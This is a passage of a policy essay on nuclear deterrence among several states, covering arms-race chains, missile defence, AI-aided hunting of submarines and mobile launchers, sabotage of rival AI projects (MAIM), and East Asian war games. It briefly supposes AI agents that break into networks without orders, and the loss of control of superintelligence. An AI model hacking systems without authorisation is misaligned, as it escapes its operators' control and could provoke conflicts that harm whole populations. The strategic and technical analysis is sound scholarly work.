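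The chain also has gaps. Rajagopalan reported that India had not responded to Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons or to the pace of its warhead production, because India wanted nuclear weapons only for retaliation. Changes in warhead numbers suggest that the effect weakens along the chain. SIPRI estimated that in January 2021 China had 350 warheads, India 156 and Pakistan 165. By January 2026, its estimates had risen by 77 percent for China, 22 percent for India and 3 percent for Pakistan. The estimates for India and Pakistan are rough, and five years may be too short for a reaction to appear. Still, if each country were matching the one before it, the Indian and Pakistani totals should have grown much more.

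The workshop participants judged that American missile defences and conventional missiles could lead to reactions in China, then India, then Pakistan, but nobody has shown that a single American decision set off this whole sequence. The papers on India and Pakistan both describe their own country's policy as "reactive and defensive". A government has an interest in blaming its build-up on somebody else, so such statements are better evidence of what it wants others to believe than of why it acted.

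### Missile defence against North Korea and then everyone

After leaving the treaty limiting missile defences, the United States placed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly to stop a small North Korean attack. Koblentz cites Russian and Chinese objections to these defences as an example of the trilemma. The system is far too small to stop an attack by Russia's or China's full forces, as Washington has long replied, but Beijing worries that it could stop the few missiles China might have left after an American first strike.

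This concern is hard to dispel because the possible attacks are similar in size. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* estimates that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 intercontinental missiles with multiple warheads and sophisticated countermeasures. In the earlier illustration of a strike on 350 Chinese silos, about 14 missiles survived. A defence that could reliably stop North Korea's 20 would have a good chance against those 14, whatever its builders intended.

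The United States also no longer justifies missile defence only by the threat from North Korea. In 2023 the Strategic Posture Commission recommended homeland defences that could defeat coercive attacks by Russia and China, as the Atlantic Council recounts. Donald Trump's executive order of January 2025 went further and called for protection against all missile attacks by peers, near-peers and rogue states. The resulting programme, Golden Dome, is to include interceptors in orbit that would try to hit missiles soon after launch.

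The Pentagon now plans to build a much smaller system first. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the first stage would connect existing systems by 2028 to defend against rogue states and "decapitation", a surprise attack meant to kill a country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new technologies. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) contrasts Guetlein's estimate of $185 billion over ten years with the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fulfils the whole order. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the orbital interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. But the Senate majority leader has indicated that Trump is unlikely to get the further $18 billion he requested.

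In a joint statement of May 2025, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, China and Russia called the larger plan, Golden Dome, deeply destabilising and said it denied the connection between offensive and defensive weapons. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, reports that they also accused Washington of seeking a first-strike capability and said this put huge obstacles in the way of arms control. Wang, in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*, reports that Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin repeated the criticism after their summit in May 2026, only days after Xi had met Trump.

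These statements don't prove that Golden Dome has changed either country's forces. It cannot have caused China's silo fields, which satellites photographed almost four years before Trump's order. The older American system is more likely to have had an effect, and the evidence is clearest for Russia. In 2018 Putin said that several new weapons were a direct response to American missile defences. They included the Avangard, which glides and manoeuvres towards its target, and the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Putin had political reasons to blame Washington, but the designs support his claim, since an interceptor built for ballistic missiles cannot stop an underwater drone.

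War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* argues that rivals will react even if the system never works, because they have to consider what it might become. This seems right for weapons that take ten years to build. A Chinese planner deciding the size of the submarine fleet in 2026 has to guess how strong American defences will be in 2035. Underestimating them could be disastrous, whereas the only harm from a guess that is too high would be the expense.

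Defenders of the American missile defence programme object that its critics treat it as uniquely destabilising. An Atlantic Council study notes that Russia and China are trying to deploy similar systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Dynamics In A Multipolar Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense World* adds India and predicts that all four countries will develop countermeasures against the others' defences. The objection is fair, but the spread of these systems makes the wider problem worse. Chinese interceptors built to stop American missiles would also weaken India's much smaller arsenal, and Pakistan has already cited regional defences as its reason for developing the Ababeel missile.

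### When allies doubt the American promise

Extended deterrence is a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. American promises have helped keep Germany, Japan and South Korea from building nuclear weapons of their own. Such a promise can become less credible even if the threat to the ally stays the same. Long-standing doubts in South Korea about whether the United States would risk its own cities to defend it grew once North Korea could hit Los Angeles.

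Ullah's *Exploring Potential Models and Trajectories for Future Arms Control Architecture* links growing doubts about American guarantees to talk of a larger French role in Europe and of Japanese and South Korean nuclear weapons. Europe has already taken steps. In July 2025 Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, which remain independent, and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. Emmanuel Macron, who ordered an increase in the French arsenal in March 2026, has also offered European allies a closer part in French nuclear planning, but only the French president can order the weapons' use.

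It is hard to tell how much of this comes from doubts about Washington. Russia's war against Ukraine would be a reason to strengthen European deterrence even if every ally trusted the United States completely. The effect on Moscow is easier to predict, since Putin already counts British and French weapons with American ones. If Britain built up to its ceiling of 260 warheads and France added, say, 50, the two would have 85 more. That is about 2 percent of Russia's stockpile, too few to threaten its ability to retaliate. But the increase would strengthen Moscow's argument that a treaty limiting only the United States and Russia leaves out part of the force Russia faces.

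South Korea and Japan have no nuclear weapons, and both belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In polls, about 70 percent of South Koreans have favoured building a national arsenal. Their government instead obtained a consultative group on nuclear planning from the United States in 2023 and repeated its commitment to the treaty. Japan has promised since 1967 not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, has questioned the third part. Dropping it would let the United States bring nuclear weapons into Japan, but the other two parts would still rule out a Japanese arsenal.

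Zhao wrote that Beijing privately accepts that American alliances have kept Japan and South Korea from going nuclear, yet sees the alliances as a grave threat. When South Korea agreed to host an American missile defence battery against the North, China suspected it of taking Washington's side. The United States therefore has a trilemma of its own in East Asia. The deployments that reassure Seoul and Tokyo alarm Beijing, but withdrawing them might lead to two more nuclear-armed states near China.

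### Russian help for North Korea

Nuclear-armed states also help each other's programmes. Britain draws its submarine missiles from a pool it shares with the United States. Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build an early-warning system. India and the United States have long complained about China's cooperation with Pakistan.

Russia and North Korea signed a treaty in June 2024 that commits each to help the other if attacked. North Korea has since sent soldiers, shells and missiles for Russia's war in Ukraine. In *The Three-Body Trap*, Lee (2026) cites reports that Russia has tried to transfer submarine reactors to North Korea. Such reports fall far short of showing that North Korea has a working nuclear submarine, and fitting a reactor into one safely would take years. Lee sees the reported transfers as part of a wider effort by America's adversaries to strain its alliances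 in several regions at once. A simpler explanation is that Russia needed ammunition and had technology to trade for it.

A nuclear-powered submarine can stay underwater for months. If North Korea had one that was quiet enough, the United States could no longer count on disarming the country, which is the task Lieber and Press would keep counterforce for. Washington would probably want more interceptors, possibly covering directions from which North Korea cannot attack today, and China would then face those interceptors too. By helping North Korea get such a submarine, Russia could therefore make China's retaliation less certain, even though Russia and China both say they oppose American missile defence.

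### Pride, budgets and old missiles

Many decisions about nuclear arsenals have little to do with rivals. In the Atlantic Council paper on arms racing discussed earlier, Kroenig argues that financial, bureaucratic and political reasons also affect whether states expand their arsenals. The United States has never tried to match Russia's short-range nuclear weapons one for one. Even Zhao, who stressed China's fear of American technology, wrote that China sometimes develops nuclear technologies just to master them, because its leaders associate falling behind with a century of foreign invasion.

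India's history raises the same doubt. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, but India waited until 1974 to test a device and until 1998 to test again. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that domestic politics explains the 1974 test better than fear of China does. A foreign threat can lead a country to develop the option of building a weapon, and its leader's political troubles at home can then determine the timing.

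One way to separate these motives is to ask whether a new weapon solves a problem that a rival has created. The Avangard and the Ababeel do, since both are meant to get past defences, but America's replacements for its ageing missiles do not. We can't use this test to determine why China built its silos, since they could serve several of the purposes Kroenig considered.

This evidence weakens the claim that American restraint would lead to Chinese restraint, and then to Indian and Pakistani restraint. If Xi wants a large arsenal mainly for prestige, cancelling Golden Dome would not change his mind. The evidence does less to weaken the claim that China's build-up spurs India, and then Pakistan, to arm, because a build-up can alarm a neighbour whatever its motive. Indian planners have to deal with China's missiles even if Beijing built them only for prestige.

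### Caps and the states outside them

A limit can therefore fail even if every party obeys it. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres is a partial example. The United States left it in 2019, officially because Russia had deployed a forbidden missile, but Trump also complained that China remained free to build such weapons. China's build-up was also one reason he called for a new treaty when New START lapsed.

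Adding China would solve that problem, but Russia could still object to the exclusion of Britain and France, and China to the exclusion of India. These objections may matter more in negotiations than in war planning, since India's arsenal is so much smaller than China's. North Korea has the smallest arsenal of the nine nuclear-armed states, yet it may be the country most able to disrupt a three-party cap from outside. If it added missiles and the United States added interceptors in response, China would have to penetrate a growing defence with a capped force. Even if no one had cheated, China could then demand a higher cap or leave the agreement.

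A cap on warheads alone does not protect China from this. The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) warns that new American interceptors would make cuts in offensive weapons harder. The Brookings group had suggested a trade in which the United States would not try to negate China's deterrent and China would not seek equal numbers. Such a bargain would still have to address North Korea, because Washington is unlikely to accept a limit on interceptors while North Korea keeps adding missiles.

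## How AI affects large and small arsenals differently

A state can lose its second-strike capability if a rival gets better at finding its weapons, interrupting its orders or shooting down its missiles, even if the rival adds no warheads. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked whether AI could make this possible. They later discussed the technical details on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They conclude that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence but could set off an arms race. Most of their examples concern the United States, Russia and China, but the outlook is worse for a country with a dozen missile launchers.

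### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are hard to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and only low-frequency sound travels far under water. Modern submarines are also very quiet, and growing ship traffic is making the oceans noisier. Winter-Levy mentions that nuclear-powered submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other.

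AI could help a navy find submarines by combining several weak signals. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and a moving submarine can leave a faint wake on the surface that radar satellites may detect. Software could compare these traces with sonar recordings and send underwater drones to investigate. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, imagines a country with a large AI lead doing this across whole oceans. The country would also use satellites that measure depth with lasers, which he says could detect even a stationary submarine at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would reveal positions only now and then, and only drones could follow a submarine continuously.

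Those drones are the main practical obstacle. Most have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances, so a navy would need an enormous number of them. It would also have to put some sensors in waters near Russia or China, where those countries keep their submarines and could sabotage the sensors. The defender can also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

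For part of the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, because they were noisier than American ones and many had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Research by Green and Long, which Winter-Levy cites, suggests that the Soviet Union was slow to adapt between the 1960s and the 1980s. Even then, in Winter-Levy's view, the United States could never have carried out a *splendid first strike*, the strategists' term for destroying an enemy's whole arsenal at once.

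Winter-Levy also cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. That forecast depends on how fast sensors improve. A paper published by OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. When the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines began its first patrol, sensors would already be better than its designers expected them to be at the end of its service life. The factor of ten is an assumption, but the example shows the difficulty of designing a weapon to last several decades when the technology for detecting it might change in five years.

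Russia, China and North Korea all use mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry missiles. American satellites, aircraft and listening stations probably already collect more data on these launchers than analysts can examine, and AI is well suited to sorting it. Engineers could even train recognition software on photographs from military parades in Beijing.

An attacker also has to hit the mobile launcher before it drives away. Suppose a launcher travels at 30 kilometres an hour and a warhead arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting. The launcher could be anywhere within 15 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 700 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres of the explosion, the attacker needs about 25 warheads to cover that area. With a delay of 10 minutes, it needs only about three, because the area shrinks with the square of the delay.

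AI can shorten the time analysts spend studying images and choosing targets, but not a missile's flight time. A land-based missile takes up to 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale points out that a submarine could fire on a low trajectory and hit a target 2,000 kilometres away in about 10 minutes.

The defender has cheap ways to respond, none of which requires frontier AI. If the launcher in the example drove twice as fast, the attacker would need about 11 warheads instead of three, although driving nuclear missiles faster makes an accident more likely. Lalwani cites work by Thomas MacDonald on other measures, such as hanging nets over roads and building decoy vehicles. In a war, the defender could also attack satellites to create gaps in their coverage.

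### Interrupting orders and stopping missiles

An attacker that cannot find every weapon might instead try to block the order to fire. The United States has more than 150 systems for nuclear command and control, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI might help an attacker track mobile and airborne command posts. It would help little against bunkers 700 metres underground, which the attacker may be unable to destroy even if it knows exactly where they are.

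AI could make more of a difference in cyber operations. An attacker might disable early-warning systems or delay orders long enough to hunt for launchers. But hackers usually need access to a network well in advance, and the defender may discover the intruders and conclude that an attack is coming. Hackers also can't test their software on the real target, so they have to build a model of a network whose details are secret.

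Even a strike that succeeded in killing a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister that may instruct them to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed.

Pimpale doubts that anyone could simply hack an early-warning system and switch it off, but he thinks attackers could use AI to find software flaws that let them delay warnings or make the warnings less trustworthy, citing the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model has found. A RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) gives a more hopeful view of defence. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, the report argues that programmers could use AI to remove many flaws before anyone installs the software.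 But hackers could also attack an AI system that guards a network, and if they controlled it, they could control the network.

Missile defence has to work within the same half-hour. The defender must detect the launches, predict the path of each warhead and destroy it while it travels at about 20 times the speed of sound. Software can speed up these calculations and may help to tell warheads from decoys. But it needs good examples to learn from, and rivals have strong reasons to hide their decoys or fly misleading ones during tests.

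Pimpale's main argument is about cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can always build missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, and that interceptors would become the better investment if they cost only $100,000. But that would require a hundredfold drop in price, since a tenfold drop would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile.

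Pimpale's evidence for a tenfold fall in costs is also thin. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of their spending, so even if AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. He gives the example of a navigation device that sells for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Some parts could clearly become much cheaper, but it is less clear that a whole missile defence system could.

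### Why the number of launchers matters

Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, independent of what happens to the others. A country with 12 launchers then has a 28 percent chance (0.9¹²) of losing all of them. A country with 200 has almost no chance of losing them all, and can expect about 20 to survive.

If the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher rises to 99 percent, it destroys all 12 launchers 89 percent of the time but all 200 only 13 percent of the time. To have an 89 percent chance against the larger force, it would need to succeed against each launcher about 99.94 percent of the time. A modest improvement in tracking could therefore allow an attacker to disarm a small nuclear power long before it could disarm a large one.

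Missile defence increases the difference. Suppose the attacker also has 44 interceptors, the current American number, and each has a 50 percent chance of hitting. A 90 percent success rate against 12 launchers with one missile each leaves one or two missiles on average. The attacker can fire four interceptors at each of these, which raises the chance that nothing gets through from 28 to about 93 percent. With 200 launchers, about 20 missiles survive and five get through, as in the earlier interceptor example.

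These figures assume that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others, which overstates the defender's chances. The launchers may all use the same radios, follow the same patrol routines or hide under the same kind of netting. If the attacker learns to recognise one of these shared features, it can find every launcher at once.

For example, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the attacker has found such a weakness and can destroy every launcher. Otherwise it has an 87.5 percent chance of destroying each launcher, so the average is still 90 percent. The table compares this case with the independent ones.

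| Chance of destroying each launcher | All 12 lost | All 200 lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent, independent | 28% | Almost never |
| 99 percent, independent | 89% | 13% |
| 90 percent on average, with a possible shared weakness | 36% | 20% |

A weakness shared by all launchers of one kind does more harm to a larger force, because the extra launchers don't help once an attacker can find them all. A mixture of submarines, trucks and silos gives better protection, since an attacker would need several discoveries at once. The United States, Russia and China can afford this mixture. Britain has only submarines and normally keeps one on patrol, so an enemy that had destroyed their port would have to find only that one. That enemy would still face the American and French arsenals. Pakistan and North Korea have no comparable nuclear protection.

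A small nuclear power can make up for some of this with decoys. Suppose it hides 12 launchers among 108 imitations and the attacker has 60 warheads to use against them. If the attacker can't tell them apart, it can hit only half of the 120 objects, and its chance of hitting all 12 real launchers is less than one in 4,000. But decoys create another shared weakness, because software that learns to recognise one imitation may recognise all 108, leaving the attacker with only the 12 real launchers to target.

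The danger to launchers also depends on which country is trying to find them. India has fewer satellites than the United States, so Pakistan's launchers may be safe from India unless it has American data. Pakistan would struggle to know whether the United States was sharing such data, so it might prepare as if it were. It could add launchers, which India would then have to consider, or give officers in the field more authority to fire.

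Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the less confidence a state has in its second-strike capability, the more likely it is to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. That would make North Korea a greater worry than the United States, even though North Korea has much less AI to adopt.

### Can defenders keep up?

People have long expected computers to make hiding impossible. In 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff, Ronald Fogelman, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. That period is over, but Pimpale, who thinks AI could threaten deterrence, still describes mobile launchers as extremely difficult to locate for long enough to strike.

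In his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of RAND argues that such predictions fail for reasons that better computers won't remove. Lin (2025), in a review of the same title, explains two of these reasons. One is that the data may be wrong, because a sensor is faulty or an enemy has planted false information. An analyst has to decide which reports to ignore, and more reports of uncertain quality won't settle that.

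The other reason is that mobile launchers may move every few hours, and computing their locations can take longer than that. Many different arrangements of launchers and decoys can fit the same observations. New data rules out some of them, but the computation needed to combine all the data can grow faster than the available computing power. Some problems of this kind are *NP-hard*, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

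Lin, a Stanford scholar who admires the book, points out that the theory describes the worst case, so real searches may be easier, and that approximate answers can be much quicker to compute than perfect ones. An approximation is more useful against a small force than a large one. A system that finds 95 percent of launchers misses 10 out of 200 but, on average, fewer than one out of 12. Geist's argument is therefore more reassuring for Russia than for North Korea.

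Geist also expects defenders to use AI for deception. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND report develops this idea of "fog of war machines", which would coordinate decoys, produce false radio traffic and move real weapons while no satellite was overhead. The defender has an advantage because it can test such tricks against its own forces, while the attacker has to guess what they will be. Geist is one of the report's seven authors, so the report does not independently confirm his book.

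Lin's review quotes Rose Gottemoeller, the New START negotiator, who worries that widespread sensors combined with AI are already making retaliatory forces vulnerable. Pimpale argues that a leading state doesn't need perfect information if it can build satellites and interceptors far more cheaply than its rival can build launchers and decoys, because it can cover more of the possibilities and rely on its defences to stop what it misses.

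Whether AI leaves a lagging state vulnerable may depend on the pace of change. Winter-Levy and Lalwani compare how quickly AI progress gives a state a military advantage with how quickly its rivals adapt. If AI improved dramatically within months, a lagging state might be vulnerable until it could build new weapons or change how it operated the old ones. It might not notice the threat, because better software for analysing existing satellite images isn't visible to everyone in the way that thousands of new interceptors are.

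The leading state would also face delays, because it would have to test the system, write plans and train its forces. It could never rehearse the whole attack. Its leader would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on a computer system's list of where every enemy weapon was. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept such a list without question.

Those who doubt that AI will make a disarming first strike possible have the better case when the target is the United States, Russia or China. An attacker would have to defeat several kinds of weapon at once, and a small error would leave enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. Their case is weaker for small arsenals, which rely mostly on concealment for protection and could lose it through a single discovery.

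Governments may react well before the technology works, however. Government Executive (2018) reported a RAND warning that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles could substantially undermine a state's sense of security. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) adds that leaders will struggle to judge how AI changes the military balance, though it also notes that AI could improve the survival of nuclear forces. A government that can't measure the danger may build more weapons, or prepare to launch them on warning of an attack, to be safe.

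### Sabotage as a deterrent

It could also try to stop the rival from developing the AI in the first place. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that nuclear powers already face this possibility. They call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence would remain in place alongside it. Their argument has five main premises:

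1. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten every rival of the state that built it. The state might use it to gain a monopoly on power, or it might lose control of it.
2. Rivals can discover such a project in time, mainly through espionage.
3. They can disable it. They might begin by secretly corrupting the training of a model, then openly attack a data centre's power or cooling by cyber means, and finally use missiles.
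4. The developer can't prevent this. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it.
5. Governments understand all this and act rationally, so none of them makes an open attempt at a monopoly.

States with small nuclear arsenals should fear a rival's AI more than states with large ones. Russia is well behind in AI, but it can still destroy American cities if its submarines and launchers stay hidden. North Korea can be much less sure that its weapons would stay hidden. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, yet have little ability to coerce it. North Korea depends on its nuclear weapons to resist coercion, so it has good reason to fear AI that could find them.

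Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also question whether the winner of an AI race could dominate everyone else. But they still list preventive war among the dangers of racing, because a government could start one merely because it believed it was about to lose everything. There is a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, although it never did so.

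Discovering a dangerous project in time may be harder than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. Satellites can photograph a large data centre but not an improvement in the software inside it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) notes that critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons often make this point. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only early, because a state with a large lead will already have trained very capable systems. A rival would therefore have to act while it still had little evidence of what the project could do.

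The work of monitoring foreign AI programmes grows quickly with the number of AI powers. If each power watches all the others, two powers need two monitoring efforts between them, three need six and five need 20. India or Pakistan could also monitor these programmes without building frontier AI, but they might have few experts able to judge whether a new model was dangerous. They could then miss a real threat or attack a harmless project.

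Disabling a rival's AI project is also easier to imagine when each state has only one. Several American companies work at the frontier, so an attack on one would leave the others running, and an attack on all of them would look much more like the start of a war. If China and the United States crippled each other's programmes, a third AI power could take the lead without having attacked anyone, and both would then have a reason to attack it.

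Extra rivals strengthen one part of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival finds its project unacceptable. For example, if each rival independently has a 20 percent chance of reaching that view, the chance of sabotage rises from 20 percent with one rival to 59 percent with four. A government facing the higher risk might hesitate to start such a project.

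But the same calculation applies to harmless projects, so more rivals also mean more mistaken attacks. Rivals might instead leave the attack to one another, since all benefit if one takes the risk. And when a training run fails, its developer may be unable to tell whether a software fault, China or Russia caused it. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this uncertainty as useful cover for the attacker. But with several possible attackers, it could lead the victim to retaliate against the wrong one.

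The threat of sabotage isn't really mutual when one side has no frontier AI. The United States and China can each damage the other's AI programme, which gives both a reason for restraint. Pakistan and North Korea have no comparable programme to lose. To deter them from sabotage, a rival would have to threaten something else, such as their economies or armed forces. Hatz cites Baum and colleagues, who suggest that threats of retaliation for attacks on important AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist. If such threats worked, they would protect data centres but also weaken the fear of sabotage on which MAIM depends.

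Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM requires no lengthy treaty negotiations, only a shared understanding of the situation. To make it safer, they propose that states agree in advance how they might respond to a dangerous project, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. Two governments might agree on these measures after a few years of talks. Agreement among all nine nuclear-armed states would be harder, because some would have to accept rules for a technology they don't possess and would have little to offer in return for the right to inspect it. Controls on chips, discussed in a later section, might make such an agreement easier to check.

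Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep AI chips away from "rogue regimes", because deterrence works only if those with dangerous AI act rationally. This could stop North Korea from becoming an AI power, but it would still have its nuclear weapons. If its leaders believed that American software was about to locate all their launchers, they might be unable to sabotage the software reliably, but they could still threaten to use the launchers before losing them.

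## How crises escalate when more than two states are involved

If North Korea threatened to fire its missiles before it lost them, other countries besides the United States would have to react. South Korea and Japan are within range, and China and Russia both border North Korea and have treaties with it. Any of these countries could make the crisis worse, sometimes without meaning to.

### Counting pairs

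A group of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Three states make 3 pairs, five make 10, and the nine nuclear-armed states make 36.

Suppose each pair of states has a 0.1 percent chance of going to war in a given year, independent of the other pairs. The yearly chance of at least one war is then 0.3 percent for three states, 1 percent for five and 3.5 percent for nine, which form 36 pairs (1 − 0.999³⁶). At 3.5 percent a year, a war within 20 years would be slightly more likely than not.

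The arithmetic is correct but rests on poor assumptions. Most of the 36 pairs have no quarrel that could plausibly lead to war, and some, such as Britain and France, are allies. A rough count gives seven hostile pairs: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea; Russia with Britain and France; and India with Pakistan and China. Nobody knows the true risk for each pair, but if only these seven carried a 0.1 percent risk, the total would be 0.7 percent. If each carried 0.5 percent, the total would be 3.4 percent, almost the same as for all 36 pairs at 0.1 percent.

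The risks are also linked. A Russian attack on a NATO country would probably bring in the United States, Britain and France together. If those three always went to war with Russia at the same time, the combined risk of war would be 0.1 percent instead of 0.3 percent, but the war would involve four nuclear-armed states. Links can also make a second war much more likely. A war over Taiwan might raise the chance of a war in Korea from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, and calculating the risk for each pair separately would leave this out.

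### Could more states make war less likely?

Deutsch and Singer (1964) argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* that having more pairs of states tends to make the system more stable, because each extra relationship is a chance for trade and shared interests that cut across hostile camps. Two governments that disagree about a border may need each other on other issues, and may have friends in common who want them to stop.

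Deutsch and Singer also argued that having more powers divides each government's attention. A government with one rival can watch it all the time, but one facing eight other powers can give each only an eighth of its attention on average. They assumed that a state moves towards war only with a country that takes up more than some minimum share of its attention, so with many powers, fewer pairs would reach that minimum. A build-up by one state would also alarm each of the others less, because it might be aimed at somebody else.

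The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in the same year that a world with two dominant powers was safer, and pointed to the relative peace since 1945. States also don't always divide their attention evenly among rivals. Pakistan's army concentrates on India however many other powers there are. A government that watches a rival less closely may also be more likely to misread it. And if divided attention does limit conflict, AI could weaken that limit, because software that sorts images and intercepted messages would let a government watch eight countries about as closely as it once watched one.

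The argument about shared interests is stronger. In May 2025 the United States could carry messages between India and Pakistan because it had working relations with both. But states can also become involved in other countries' wars through such relationships. Pakistan, for example, fought India partly with Chinese aircraft and missiles.

### How a third state can make a crisis worse

Litwak, who studied three-way rivalry, divides escalation into accidental, inadvertent and instrumental. Instrumental escalation is when a government escalates on purpose to gain something. A third state can contribute to each kind.

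A signal meant for one rival can alarm another. If the United States sends bombers to Guam to warn North Korea, Chinese officers will see aircraft that can also reach China. With nine nuclear-armed states, seven others might also see any signal that one sends to another. Image-recognition software could help all of them notice the bombers sooner, but they couldn't tell from a photograph which country the United States meant to warn.

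An alert in one region can also look like preparation for war in another. The direct route for an American land-based missile aimed at North Korea passes over Russia, whose radar operators would have minutes to judge where it was going. *Strategic stability in a new era* (2025) describes a similar danger in China, which keeps nuclear and conventional missiles together and has some missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. Beijing could mistake an American attack on the conventional missiles for an attack on its nuclear force. AI might predict a missile's path faster than an operator could, but its errors would be hard to estimate in advance because it would have few real examples of missiles crossing a third country during a war.

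An ally or patron may supply one side with weapons or intelligence. That side then fights better than its opponent expected, and the opponent has to decide whether to treat the supplier as an enemy too. AI could make this help faster and harder to detect. A supplier could use AI to analyse its own satellite images and pass on only a list of coordinates, which is little enough data to send over an ordinary encrypted connection.

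A government may also blame the wrong state for an attack. Strategists call a war between two states a *catalytic war* if a third party provoked it. Suppose a warning satellite fails during a crisis and investigators rule out a technical fault. If only one hostile state could have attacked it, they know whom to blame. But if four states are equally likely suspects, a government that blames the one it is already confronting has a three in four chance of being wrong. Hackers could also use AI to imitate another country's code and language. AI agents that break into networks without orders (discussed in a later section) would add suspects that no government controls.

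A weaker state may escalate to bring in a protector. It might move nuclear weapons where American satellites will see them, hoping that the United States will restrain its enemy. This signal is safer if the enemy doesn't notice it, but as commercial satellite images and software to search them become more common, the enemy probably will notice, and may prepare to attack the weapons.

These effects of AI are inferences from what the technology can do. The best-supported effect is faster image analysis, which armed forces already use. The idea that AI will help someone provoke a nuclear war between two other states is much more speculative.

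### War games over Taiwan and Korea

*A rising nuclear double-threat in East Asia* (Garlauskas, Gilbert and Imai, 2025) describes two exercises called Guardian Tiger, which the Atlantic Council ran with support from a Pentagon agency. More than 60 American officials, military officers and outside experts took part. Three groups represented different levels of the US government and military, while smaller groups within the organisers' control team played the Chinese and North Korean leaders and America's allies. Both scenarios were set in 2030 and excluded direct Russian involvement.

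The first exercise began with a limited North Korean attack on South Korean ships, aircraft and island bases. South Korea struck back on its own, and North Korea used chemical weapons against two military sites. China then sent forces into North Korea, with North Korea's permission, to limit what the Americans and South Koreans could do. South Korea, worried about American restraint, struck again on its own. North Korea responded with a small nuclear explosion at sea, ostensibly aimed at a South Korean destroyer, and the American groups could not agree on how to respond.

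In a second version of this scenario, North Korea fired a nuclear missile at a naval base shared by the United States and South Korea. It had not consulted or warned China, but it expected the Chinese forces on its territory to protect it by deterring American nuclear retaliation.

The second exercise started with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. When the landing faltered, China fired missiles over the Korean peninsula at American bases in Japan and warned only North Korea. The United States spread F-35 fighters across Japan, including some that could carry nuclear bombs. The players representing China and those representing North Korea said afterwards that this had been a critical concern. The United States avoided striking the Chinese mainland to limit the war, but the players representing China took this as proof that their nuclear deterrent was working.

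In an exercise simulating a war over Taiwan, North Korea hesitated at first but became bolder as the war grew and after it had set up a military coordination centre with China. It eventually hit a South Korean airbase with a low-yield nuclear weapon. The exercise director ruled that the American and South Korean presidents would try to remove the North Korean regime, even though the fighting around Taiwan had used up many of the forces and munitions they needed.

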